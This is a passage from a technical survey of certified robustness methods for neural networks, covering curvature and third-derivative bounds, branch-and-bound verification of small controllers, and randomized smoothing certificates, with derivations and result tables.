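| softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 16.2% | 100 |
| low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 17.7% | 160 |
| gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% | 270 |
| low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% | 500 |
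| adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% | 500 |

The low-curvature design alone cut normalised curvature by a factor of four but barely improved robustness, because the gradient stayed as large as before. This fits the formula for the certified radius, which can never exceed m/g however small K is. A gradient penalty alone more than doubled accuracy under attack, and adding the low-curvature design raised it by another 4.6 points. The combination came within 2.3 points of adversarial training and took 70% of the time per epoch. Against a stronger version of PGD, its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training.

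Much of the design may be unnecessary on this network. Centred softplus alone reduced normalised curvature to 57, and capped batch normalisation alone reduced it to 66. Spectral normalisation of the convolutions, which takes the most computation, left it at 359 when used alone, probably because batch normalisation restored the scale. Ordinary softplus with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, matched the full design with no extra computation. The full design combined with a gradient penalty also reduced normalised curvature on CIFAR-100 from 86 to 24 for VGG-11, an 11-layer network without skip connections.

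Gradient penalties also scale to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports training robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) reports that a gradient penalty achieves 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet with 60% of the computation of adversarial training, which achieves 56%. This result depends critically on smooth activations, probably because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly near an image.

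### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the boundary between classes bends in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. The training method mattered much more for curvature than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

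Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that larger learning rates lead to lower input curvature. They aim to stabilise gradient-based explanations of a network's answers, and they tested the idea on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their method adds almost no training time, while training with an explicit curvature penalty took about four times as long but gave the highest accuracy. Their proof covers average behaviour near the end of training under several idealised assumptions, so it does not bound any individual network's curvature.

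The best activation for adversarial training may be a poor one for certification. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) favoured gently curved activations, but *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) found that robust accuracy peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a softplus sharpened to a maximum second derivative of 7 reached 54.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.4% for ReLU. Each setting had only one training run. Ordinary softplus has a maximum second derivative of 0.25, so with the same weights the sharpened version would make a layer's curvature constant 28 times larger. Yu and colleagues explain their result by the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas a certificate uses the Hessian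 with respect to the input.

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposes measuring how fast successive input derivatives grow, but tests this only on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem.

### From test images to a whole region

Measurements on some images may not hold for others. Srinivas and colleagues found that Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was almost the same on both. Overconfidence on the training images could explain this, since it shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian of the loss.

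Measuring curvature in random directions around an image can also miss the directions where it is highest. Paiton and colleagues found much higher boundary curvature in the directions of adversarial examples than in random ones, where the difference between ordinary and adversarial training was also smaller. Srinivas and colleagues found gradients about ten times more stable in low-curvature networks when they added random noise to images, but they didn't search for the worst direction in this test.

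Comparing gradients at two points a fixed distance apart can miss curvature between them, even when the step is in the right direction. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) studied networks trained against a single-step attack of size 8/255. Such training sometimes collapses, leaving the network accurate against that attack but almost defenceless against PGD. In one collapsed network, single-step attacks of size 2/255 succeeded far more often than those of size 6/255, which means the loss rises and then falls along the attack direction. CURE also uses a fixed step, so its tests with stronger attacks are essential.

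The measurements give a lower limit on the maximum, because some image must have a Hessian norm at least as large as the average. Any valid global constant for the loss of the standard ResNet-18 is therefore at least 6,062. The correct class is certain to be predicted only while its probability exceeds one half, so that the loss is below 0.693. Even if the loss and gradient at the image are both zero, the certified radius is at most √(2 × 0.693 / 6,062), or 0.015. For the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty, this limit rises to 0.095. That is less than half the radius of 0.2 at which 42.7% of images withstood PGD, assuming the same pixel scale. Even a perfect global bound on the curvature of the loss would therefore fail to certify many images that appear robust. A bound for the margin, or for a small region around each image, could certify more of them.

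A proven bound would be much looser than the maximum. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, and spectral normalisation doesn't make them 1-Lipschitz, because each block adds its input back to its output. Even if every γ were 1, the simple Lipschitz bound would be 2 per block and 256 for all eight. If each block's Jacobian had a Lipschitz constant of c, the recursion of Entesari and colleagues would give 2⁷ × 255 × c, or 32,640c, compared with 8c if the blocks were 1-Lipschitz.

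## Local Hessian bounds and third-derivative bounds for small controllers

A curvature constant that holds only on a small region can be much smaller than one that holds for every input. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes such local constants and uses them to verify neural network controllers, which take a few measurements as input instead of thousands of pixels. In May 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab added a bound on the third derivative in a method called HITAB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds).

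For a controller, the usual task is to find the largest value an output f can take over a box of inputs. The same mathematics applies to a classifier with margin m. If the largest value of −m over a box is below zero, m is positive everywhere in the box and the classifier's answer cannot change there. Both papers test only controllers and small random networks, though Sharifi and Fazlyab mention adversarial robustness as a possible later use.

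### Bounding the Hessian on a region

The local method first uses interval bounds or CROWN to find the range of values that can enter each neuron when the network's input stays in the region. This range limits the neuron's derivatives. For example, if the input to a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 3, the neuron's slope lies between 0.01 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most 0.64 in size instead of 0.77.

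Sharifi and Fazlyab put these local values into the 2020 formula of Singla and Feizi:

K = Σ A_k² max_j (h_j S_kj)

A_k is again a Lipschitz bound for the first k layers, and S_kj again bounds neuron j's effect on the output, but h_j is now the neuron's largest second derivative within the region. Singla and Feizi's local version for deeper networks used the largest values reached by any neuron. Sharifi and Fazlyab use separate values for each neuron, so one steep neuron no longer loosens the bound for the others.

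They also replace the product of layer norms in A_k with a local version of LipLT, which again splits a straight line off each activation, σ(z) = dz + ψ(z). The global version sets d halfway between the smallest and largest slopes, which can give a looser bound than the product of norms when the slope ranges differ between neurons. In a two-neuron example from the paper, where one neuron's slopes lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the other's between 0.6 and 0.7, the product of norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 6.22 and the halfway line gives 6.56. Setting d to half of each neuron's largest slope gives 6.09, and Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that this choice is never worse than the product of norms. Optimising d numerically gives 5.96, which is nearly the tightest bound possible, because the worst combination of slopes in these ranges gives 5.95.

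They compared three ways of computing A_k on 200 random networks with 2 to 11 layers, 6 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer. LipSDP, which finds Lipschitz constants by semidefinite programming, gave the tightest Hessian bounds but was the slowest. The product of norms was the fastest and loosest, and local LipLT was between them in speed and tightness.

### A Taylor model of the whole network

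A Taylor model is a polynomial approximation with a proven limit on its error. Some earlier verifiers for controllers, such as Verisig 2.0, approximate each neuron by a Taylor model and carry the errors through the network. Sharifi and Fazlyab expand the whole network at once, using its exact value and gradient at the centre of the box. If each of the d inputs can move by at most ε, the output is at most

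f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ + Kdε²/2

This is the earlier l-infinity margin bound with the signs reversed, except that K only has to hold inside the box. The formula gives the exact maximum of the quadratic model, so all the looseness comes from K. Sharifi and Fazlyab also prove that the bound never gets looser when the expansion point moves a short way from the centre towards the corner where the model is largest.

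They contrast the model with CROWN, whose enclosing lines generally match neither the network's value nor its gradient at the centre. But matching the gradient doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the maximum. Their example is a single neuron, tanh(x₁ − 2x₂), on a box around the origin. If each input can move by 0.1, the true maximum is 0.291. CROWN's usual upper line gives 0.296, while the Taylor model gives 0.327 even with a local curvature constant. A single neuron suits CROWN unusually well, because there are no later layers where relaxation errors can build up.

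### Branch and bound on larger boxes

The quadratic term makes the Taylor bound too loose to be useful on a large box, so Sharifi and Fazlyab split the box. They compute the Lipschitz bound and the Taylor bound for each piece and keep the smaller one. They also track the highest output value proved possible so far and discard any piece whose upper bound is below it, because that piece cannot contain the maximum. They split the remaining pieces until the upper and lower bounds on the maximum differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

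The main test uses a simulated quadrotor drone whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. A tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimisation at every step. The drone has to reach the origin without hitting either of two spherical obstacles. For each of ten 0.1-second steps, the verifier computes a set containing every state the drone could reach. The table gives averages over five runs.

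| Bound | Source of Lipschitz constants | Branches at tolerance 0.01 | Seconds | Branches at tolerance 0.001 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only | LipSDP | 4.89 million | 679 | not reported | not reported |
| with curvature | product of norms | 1.67 million | 711 | 2.3 million | 954 |
| with curvature | local LipLT | 0.93 million | 375 | 1.7 million | 663 |
| with curvature | LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 | 1.1 million | 455 |

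With LipSDP constants, adding curvature reduced the number of branches by a factor of 10.6 and the time by a factor of 3.7. With constants from the product of norms, the curvature method needed only a third as many branches as the Lipschitz method but took slightly longer. The quality of the constants therefore mattered about as much as adding curvature. LipSDP took 7.4 seconds to compute the constants and LipLT took 0.16, but the extra time was well worth it on a network this small.

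These timings also show that the program did not recompute the constants for every box, since 0.16 seconds is far too short for 930,000 calculations. Most of the benefit of splitting must therefore come from the smaller ε² in the curvature term, rather than from a smaller K for each box.

The Lipschitz-only method, ReachLipBnB, also failed to prove that the drone avoids the obstacles, because it reached the memory limit of 20,000 active boxes, while the curvature method succeeded. On the double integrator, a simpler system with two inputs, the curvature method reduced the number of branches from 1,900 to 600 and the time from 0.95 to 0.4 seconds.

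### Adding the third derivative

The curvature bound assumes the largest possible curvature everywhere in the box. Entesari and Fazlyab instead compute the exact Hessian H at the centre and bound how fast it can change. Let T be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, so that moving the input by a distance s changes the Hessian by at most Ts in norm. For a step δ of length r, integrating the second derivative twice along the line from x to x + δ gives

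f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + ∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵗ δᵀ(H(x + sδ) − H)δ ds dt

At a fraction s of the way along the line, the Hessian differs from H by at most Tsr, so the integrand is at most Tsr³. The double integral of s is 1/6, so the remainder is at most Tr³/6.

Finding the exact maximum of this cubic model over a ball is harder than for the quadratic model, so Entesari and Fazlyab bound each term separately. Over a ball of radius ε, the output is at most

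f(x) + gε + λε²/2 + Tε³/6

Here g is the length of the gradient and λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if every eigenvalue is negative. They found that solving for the maximum numerically took more computation and gave only modest improvements.

Compared with the curvature bound, the new bound replaces Kε²/2 with λε²/2 + Tε³/6. It is at least as tight whenever

ε ≤ 3(K − λ)/T

For a margin, the signs reverse and λ becomes the size of the most negative eigenvalue. The second derivative of tanh is −0.136 at x = 2 and at most 0.770 in size anywhere. The third derivative is at most 2 in size, so the third-derivative bound at x = 2 is better up to a distance of 3 × (0.770 − 0.136)/2 = 0.95 and worse beyond it. The table compares the lowest margin that each method guarantees at two distances.

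| | Lipschitz | Curvature | Third derivative | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin within 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Lowest margin within 1.4 | −0.44 | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Certified radius | 0.96 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 2 |

The certified radius is smaller with the third derivative than without it, because the boundary lies beyond the range where the extra derivative helps. Higher derivatives help more in smaller regions because their terms shrink faster. Halving ε halves the Lipschitz term, divides the curvature term by four and divides the third-derivative term by eight. A third-derivative bound is therefore better suited to branch and bound, which keeps producing smaller regions, than to a single certificate around an image.

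### Bounding the change of the Hessian layer by layer

To find T for a whole network, Entesari and Fazlyab extend the composition rule for curvature constants by one derivative. For functions of one variable, the new rule bounds the third derivative of h(x) = f(g(x)) by

T_h ≤ T_f L_g³ + 3 K_f K_g L_g + L_f T_g

In the first term, the outer function's third derivative is multiplied by L_g three times, once for each differentiation. The middle term combines the curvatures of the two functions, and in the last term the outer function scales the inner function's third derivative. For tanh(tanh(x)), the rule gives a bound of 5.78, while the true maximum is 4.

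The activation's second derivative must now be Lipschitz as well. Tanh, sigmoid and softplus satisfy this condition, but ELU does not, although it works with curvature certificates.

The rule is more sensitive to loose Lipschitz constants than the curvature rule. If L_g is twice as large as it should be, the first term becomes eight times too large, while the corresponding curvature term becomes four times too large.

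For layers with many neurons, the recursion computes a separate T for every neuron. It multiplies the previous layer's constants by the absolute values of the weights and adds the results, so it ignores cancellation, as the 2020 bound did. For a random square weight matrix of norm 1, this sum increases the constants by a factor of about 2.3 with 32 neurons and 13 with 1,024. The quadrotor's controller is therefore easier for the method than an image classifier would be, even without considering the number of inputs.

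### HITAB on the quadrotor

Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the quadrotor test with the same 6×32×32×3 architecture. They compared HITAB with the 2024 curvature method, using LipLT constants for both. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs, and the last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of branches.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Seconds | Milliseconds per branch |
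|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | curvature | 908.0k ± 36.5k | 320.4 ± 13.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119.7k ± 9.3k | 108.7 ± 11.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | curvature | 1,613k ± 113.8k | 555.0 ± 44.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434.8k ± 26.4k | 531.4 ± 37.1 | 1.22 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB needed 7.6 times fewer branches and ran three times faster. At 0.001, it needed 3.7 times fewer branches, but each one took 3.6 times as long, so it finished only 24 seconds sooner, which is less than the variation between runs.

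A tighter tolerance leads to smaller boxes, which should favour HITAB, yet its advantage in the number of branches halved. Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain this. Their closed formula might explain why the advantage would level off, but not why it fell. The formula maximises the gradient and Hessian terms separately, although the two usually peak at different points. The resulting error shrinks only with the square of the box size, as it does for the curvature bound, so on very small boxes HITAB is better by a roughly constant factor.

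At the tighter tolerance, better constants may save more time than HITAB does. The curvature method with LipSDP constants took 455 seconds in the 2024 test, while HITAB took 531 in the 2026 test. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the 2026 set-up seems to have been faster, since the curvature method with LipLT took 663 seconds in 2024 and 555 in 2026. Combining HITAB with LipSDP might be faster still.

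Each extra derivative order adds computation for every box. Besides the output and gradient that the curvature bound uses, HITAB needs the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. With six inputs, the Hessian has only 36 entries, and Entesari and Fazlyab found it fastest to compute all of them. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image would have 9.4 million entries. Iterative methods can find the largest eigenvalue without storing the matrix, but they approach it from below, so stopping early would underestimate it and invalidate the bound. The current program runs only on a CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a GPU version to be considerably faster.

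### Why the number of inputs matters

Both controller methods use l2 constants for l-infinity boxes, whose corners lie ε√d from the centre. Higher-order bounds raise this distance to a higher power.

| Term | Size in the box | Factor for 6 inputs | Factor for 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | Lε√d | 2.4 | 55 |
| curvature | Kε²d/2 | 6 | 3,072 |
| third derivative | Tε³d^(3/2)/6 | 15 | 170,000 |

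The last two columns give the power of d alone. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and a zero gradient, and each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by up to 1/255. The curvature certificate covers this box if K is below 42. With six inputs and the same ε and margin, K could be as large as 21,700. For the image at 8/255, a common perturbation size in tests on CIFAR-10, K would have to be below 0.66.

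HITAB's version of the formula also multiplies the exact Hessian term by d, because it replaces the box with the ball that encloses it. For a box with equal sides, the condition under which the third derivative helps becomes

ε ≤ 3(K − λ)/(T√d)

The largest useful ε is thus 2.4 times smaller than in l2 for the quadrotor and 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

Splitting the input box is impractical in high dimensions. Halving one side of a cube reduces the curvature term by 12.5% in six dimensions but by only 0.024% in 3,072 dimensions. Halving every side once produces 64 boxes in six dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ in 3,072.

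### GenBaB and splitting neurons

A verifier can avoid this problem by splitting the ranges of neurons instead of the inputs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this for smooth activations with GenBaB, which uses linear relaxation. If the straight lines that enclose the activations are too far apart to prove robustness, GenBaB splits one neuron's range in two. Each half is narrower, so the lines fit the curve more closely.

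Smooth activation functions have no obvious splitting point like ReLU's bend at zero, so GenBaB computes the best splitting point for many possible ranges before verification starts and stores the results in a table. This took between 49 and 112 seconds for feedforward networks. GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already calculated.

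Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They left out images that plain CROWN could verify and images on which the PGD attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the 100 remaining images the verifier proved robust with and without splitting, so the figures are not certified accuracies.

| Activation | Layers × neurons | Without splitting | GenBaB |
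|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GeLU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

GenBaB also has trouble with deeper and wider networks, and splitting helps little when the initial bounds are very loose. On a six-layer tanh network for MNIST, the verifier proved 65 of 100 images robust both with and without splitting, although PGD attacks succeeded on only 6.

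The method also handles vision transformers, which contain multiplication, division and exponentials. On one small transformer, GenBaB verified 72 of 92 images, compared with 3 without splitting. It verified 70 when it split only the ReLU neurons, so most of the gain came from those.

One result in the comparison shows that verifiers need checking. Another group had reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on a nine-layer sigmoid network, but PGD found adversarial examples for 8 of the 100, so at least 4 of the proofs must be wrong.

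Entesari and Fazlyab cite GenBaB as a verifier for smooth networks but leave it out of the quadrotor test. They compare their method only with the 2024 curvature method, which Fazlyab also helped develop. The test shows that using a third derivative can improve a curvature method, but not that either method is faster than linear relaxation on a small controller. GenBaB has results for inputs with 3,072 entries, and neither Taylor method has been tried on inputs that large.

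### Verified derivatives in physics

Linear relaxation can also bound derivatives directly. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to networks that approximate the solution of a partial differential equation. Such an equation relates a function to its derivatives, and the residual measures how far a network is from satisfying it. To prove that the residual is small everywhere, a verifier has to bound the network's first and second derivatives over the whole domain.

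Their method, ∂-CROWN, writes these derivatives as recursions through the layers and bounds σ′ and σ″ above and below by straight lines, as CROWN does for σ. It reuses CROWN's bounds on the neurons' inputs, so the number of steps grows linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically.

Eiras and colleagues also show that sampling can miss large residuals. For a network that models how contaminants spread through groundwater, the largest residual they found was 0.0011 with 10,000 random points and 21.09 with a million.

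∂-CROWN bounds the second derivative with respect to one input at a time, which is enough for the equations that Eiras and colleagues study. They say an extension to mixed derivatives would be trivial to derive. A curvature certificate built this way would need a bound on every distinct entry of the Hessian. There are 21 such entries for the quadrotor's six inputs and 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

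## Randomized smoothing as a source of curvature bounds

The curvature bounds of Singla and Feizi and of Entesari and colleagues depend on a network's weights and get looser with every layer. Randomized smoothing provides a bound that depends on neither the weights nor the depth. It replaces the network with its average output when random noise is added to the input, and this averaging limits how fast the gradient of the result can change.

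### The smoothed classifier and its standard radius

Suppose a base network chooses between two classes, A and B. Let b(x) be 1 if it answers A and 0 if it answers B, and let ξ be a vector of independent Gaussian noise values with standard deviation s. The smoothed score is the probability of the answer A under noise:

p(x) = E[b(x + ξ)]

The smoothed classifier answers A wherever p exceeds 1/2. Its standard certified radius in l2 is

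r = s Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, the radius is 1.28s.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In the worst case, the base network has a flat boundary at a distance of 1.28s from x and predicts B everywhere beyond it. Noise around x then crosses the boundary 10% of the time. Moving x straight to the boundary raises that to 50%, and moving it any further in that direction changes the smoothed network's answer to B.

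The standard radius is a Lipschitz certificate. Levine and colleagues explain that the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/s for any base network and equals zero at the decision boundary. The untransformed score p has a constant of 0.399/s, which would certify a radius of only 1.00s at p = 0.9.

These results assume only that b lies between 0 and 1, so the base network can have any depth and any activation, including ReLU. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, and holds only with high probability. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so implementations estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. They typically choose the class from about 100 copies, then use a larger, independent batch to compute a lower bound on p that has a 0.1% chance of being too high. With more than two classes, they usually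 certify that the top class's probability stays above 1/2, and therefore above that of all the other classes combined.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8s. A million copies raise the radius to 4.35s. By comparison, the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues takes one forward pass and nine gradients per CIFAR-10 image.

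### A Hessian bound for any base network

The smoothed score has derivatives of every order, even though b jumps between 0 and 1, because differentiation can act on the smooth Gaussian density instead of on b. For a unit vector u, the second derivative of p in the direction u is

uᵀ∇²p(x)u = (1/s²) E[b(x + ξ)(z² − 1)]

where z = u·ξ/s is a standard normal variable. The factor z² − 1 is positive where |z| is above 1 and negative where it is below 1. The expectation is therefore largest if b is 1 exactly where |z| > 1, and smallest if b is 1 exactly where |z| < 1. Let φ be the standard normal density. The function −zφ(z) has derivative (z² − 1)φ(z), so the two extremes are 2φ(1) and −2φ(1). This gives the curvature constant

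K = 2φ(1)/s² ≈ 0.484/s²

No smaller constant holds for every base network, because a network that outputs A only within a slab of thickness 2s centred on x attains the bound exactly.

An appendix by Singla and Feizi proves a weaker version, with K = 1/s². They bound the z² term and the −1 term separately, as though b could be 1 everywhere in one term and 0 everywhere in the other. The derivation here keeps the two terms together and gives the constant 0.484/s², which is about half as large. With s = 0.25, this constant is 7.7, whether the network has two layers or a hundred.

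### The quadratic certificate applied to smoothing

With this K, the quadratic radius formula applies to the margin m = p − 1/2. The gradient of p has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s, which is 0.176/s at p = 0.9. At that p, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.97s for a gradient of this length and 1.29s for a zero gradient. The standard radius is 1.28s in both cases. With Singla and Feizi's constant, the formula's two radii would be 0.74s and 0.89s.

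The next table repeats this illustration for other values of p. Its last column uses a formula from Levine and colleagues to give the largest radius that any certificate could guarantee given only p and a gradient of zero. All radii are in units of s.

| p | Standard | Quadratic, largest gradient | Quadratic, zero gradient | Best possible, zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
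| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 2.58 |

The quadratic certificate does well only when p is low and the gradient is small. Since m is at most 1/2, its radius can never exceed 1.44s, while the standard radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. Above p = 0.90, the quadratic radius is smaller than the standard one even when the gradient is zero. This is because the certificate uses the largest possible curvature, K, at every point, but a smoothed score close to 1 cannot curve that strongly.

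The quadratic formula does not apply to the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p), because that score has no finite curvature constant. If the base network outputs A in a slab extending a distance a·s on each side of x, the score's second derivative at x is close to −a/s² for large a, so its magnitude grows without limit as the slab widens.

### The tight second-order certificate

Levine and colleagues avoid the loss by dropping the quadratic. They ask which base network, among all those with the same p and gradient length g at x, puts the smoothed classifier's boundary closest to x.

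Their proof first reduces the problem to one dimension. Only the position along the direction of the perturbation matters, so they average b over all the other directions, which leaves a function of one variable with values between 0 and 1. Its mean under the noise must equal p, and g limits how far its values can lean to one side. Moving the input by r multiplies the weight of each point by an exponential function of its position. (The printed exponent lacks a factor of r/s, which doesn't affect the argument.)

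The problem is then to minimise a weighted average under two linear constraints. By Lagrange multipliers, the worst function equals 1 wherever the exponential lies below a particular straight line, and 0 elsewhere. An exponential curve lies below a straight line on at most one interval, so the worst base network outputs A in a slab between two parallel flat boundaries and B on both sides of it.

Let a be the probability that noise falls on the far side of the slab, away from the direction of the attack. The gradient determines a through

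φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = sg

and after a perturbation of length r the smoothed score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/s) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/s)

The certified radius is the r at which this falls to 1/2. If the gradient has the largest length that p allows, then a is zero, the slab becomes a half-space, and the certified radius is the standard one. If the gradient is zero, the slab is centred on x.

At p = 0.9, a centred slab, which corresponds to zero gradient, leaves 5% of the noise on each side. Each boundary is 1.645s from the centre, and the certified radius is 1.64s, 28% more than the standard one. With half the largest possible gradient, the radius is 1.43s, a 12% gain. At p = 0.99, even a zero gradient increases the radius by only 11%.

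The gain is limited because the gradient can be zero even when the wrong answers lie in just two regions on opposite sides of the input, whose contributions cancel. According to Levine and colleagues, the effect is similar to halving the probability of a wrong answer, but slightly weaker because noise still reaches the region on the far side. This shortfall matters most when p is low. At p = 0.6, the radius with a zero gradient is 0.68s, while halving the probability of a wrong answer would give the standard radius at p = 0.8, which is 0.84s.

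For every possible pair of p and g, some base network makes the bound exact, so no proof can certify a larger l2 radius from these two numbers alone. Knowing the gradient's direction would not help either. Levine and colleagues call this a fundamental negative result. The same curvature limit implies that smoothed classifiers cannot reproduce every Lipschitz function.

They tested the certificate with 100 million samples per point on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes spiral around each other. The standard radii of the two classes already nearly touched in many places, which left little room for improvement. The clearest gains were near the middle of the class that the other surrounds, where the smoothed score is near a peak and its gradient is small.

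### The cost of estimating the gradient

A certificate needs an upper confidence bound on g, because a larger gradient means a smaller radius. (The main text of Levine and colleagues mistakenly asks for a lower bound, but their appendix has it right.) Backpropagation is no help, because b is constant except where it jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the jumps carry all the information. The alternative is the identity

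∇p(x) = E[ξ b(x + ξ)]/s²

which needs only the network's answers. Each sample contributes its own noise vector if the answer is A and nothing otherwise.

Levine and colleagues estimate the squared length of the gradient directly, because estimating every entry separately would add up thousands of small errors. They draw samples in pairs, take the dot product of the two noise vectors if both answers are A, and average over the pairs. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the number of input entries, d.

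Under their error bound, estimating the gradient takes many samples even in the most favourable case, where the true gradient is zero. The estimate adds information only when its error is smaller than the upper bound that p alone places on the squared gradient. For p = 0.9 and a total failure probability of 0.1%, split between p and g, reaching that accuracy takes about 13 million samples for a 7 × 7 image and about 790 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

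The experiments match this calculation. On MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains below 10 million samples. With few samples, the new certificate can even be smaller than the standard one, because it uses half of the permitted failure probability for the gradient, which weakens the bound on p. After they reduced each image to its ten main components, they saw a marginal gain with a million samples.

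### Gaussian dipole smoothing

Gaussian dipole smoothing, from the same work, obtains similar information without depending on d. For each noise vector ξ, it runs the base network on x + ξ and x − ξ. It then estimates S, the probability that both predictions are A, and N = p − S, the probability that the first is A and the second is B.

If both answers are B, the two wrong points lie on opposite sides of x, and a perturbation towards one moves away from the other. A large share of such pairs therefore rules out the worst case behind the standard radius. The smoothed score after a perturbation of length r is at least

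Φ(Φ⁻¹(N) − r/s) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2) − r/s) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − S)/2) − r/s)

At p = 0.9, the radius depends on how many of the 10% of wrong answers have another wrong answer opposite them. If all of them do, the radius is 1.64s, the same as when the gradient is zero. If none do, it is 1.28s, the same as the standard radius. If wrong answers on the two sides occur independently, it is 1.31s, only 2% larger than the standard radius.

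These figures assume exact knowledge of S and N. In practice, dipole smoothing gets half as many independent samples from the same number of forward passes, and it must bound two quantities instead of one. Levine and colleagues still found modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly with a million samples. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples were enough for some benefit at noise levels of 0.25 and above.

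Most of the gain went to images with small radii. Where the radius was already large, the extra estimation error typically reduced it by less than 1%. For instance, with s = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, an image whose noisy copies are all classified correctly has a standard radius of 1.91 and a dipole radius of 1.89. More noise increases the benefit, because it lowers p, but it also lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests each covered 500 images at 100,000 samples per image, but only 100 images at a million samples per image.

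### Larger gains in other norms

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently found the same l2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They call it first-order, while Levine and colleagues call it second-order. They focus mainly on the whole region that can be certified using p and the gradient, which is not a ball.

The region is convex and symmetric around the line of the gradient. It extends furthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. The l2 radius depends only on that shortest distance, so most of the extra volume does not increase it. Radii in other norms can benefit from more of the volume because the worst perturbations in those norms need not point directly opposite the gradient.

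In l1, where the size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute entries, the worst perturbation changes a single entry. Suppose p = 0.9 and the gradient is as long as possible and spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image. The base network must then have a flat boundary perpendicular to the gradient, at a distance of 1.28s. Changing a single entry moves the image almost parallel to that boundary, so it has to go 55 times as far to reach it. The l1 radius is therefore 71s, compared with the 1.28s that the standard method certifies. This gain comes from the long gradient, which in l2 would remove the gain entirely.

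The obstacle is again the number of samples. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a useful estimate of the full gradient vector would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. But the radii depend only on certain norms of the gradient, and two of these are much easier to estimate.

- For the largest absolute entry, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of d.
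- For the l2 length, it grows with √d. The method averages the noise vectors in two separate batches and takes the dot product of the two averages, which in effect compares every sample in one batch with every sample in the other. Levine and colleagues use each sample in only one pair, so their number grows with d.
- For the sum of absolute entries, it still grows with d. The l-infinity radius needs this sum.

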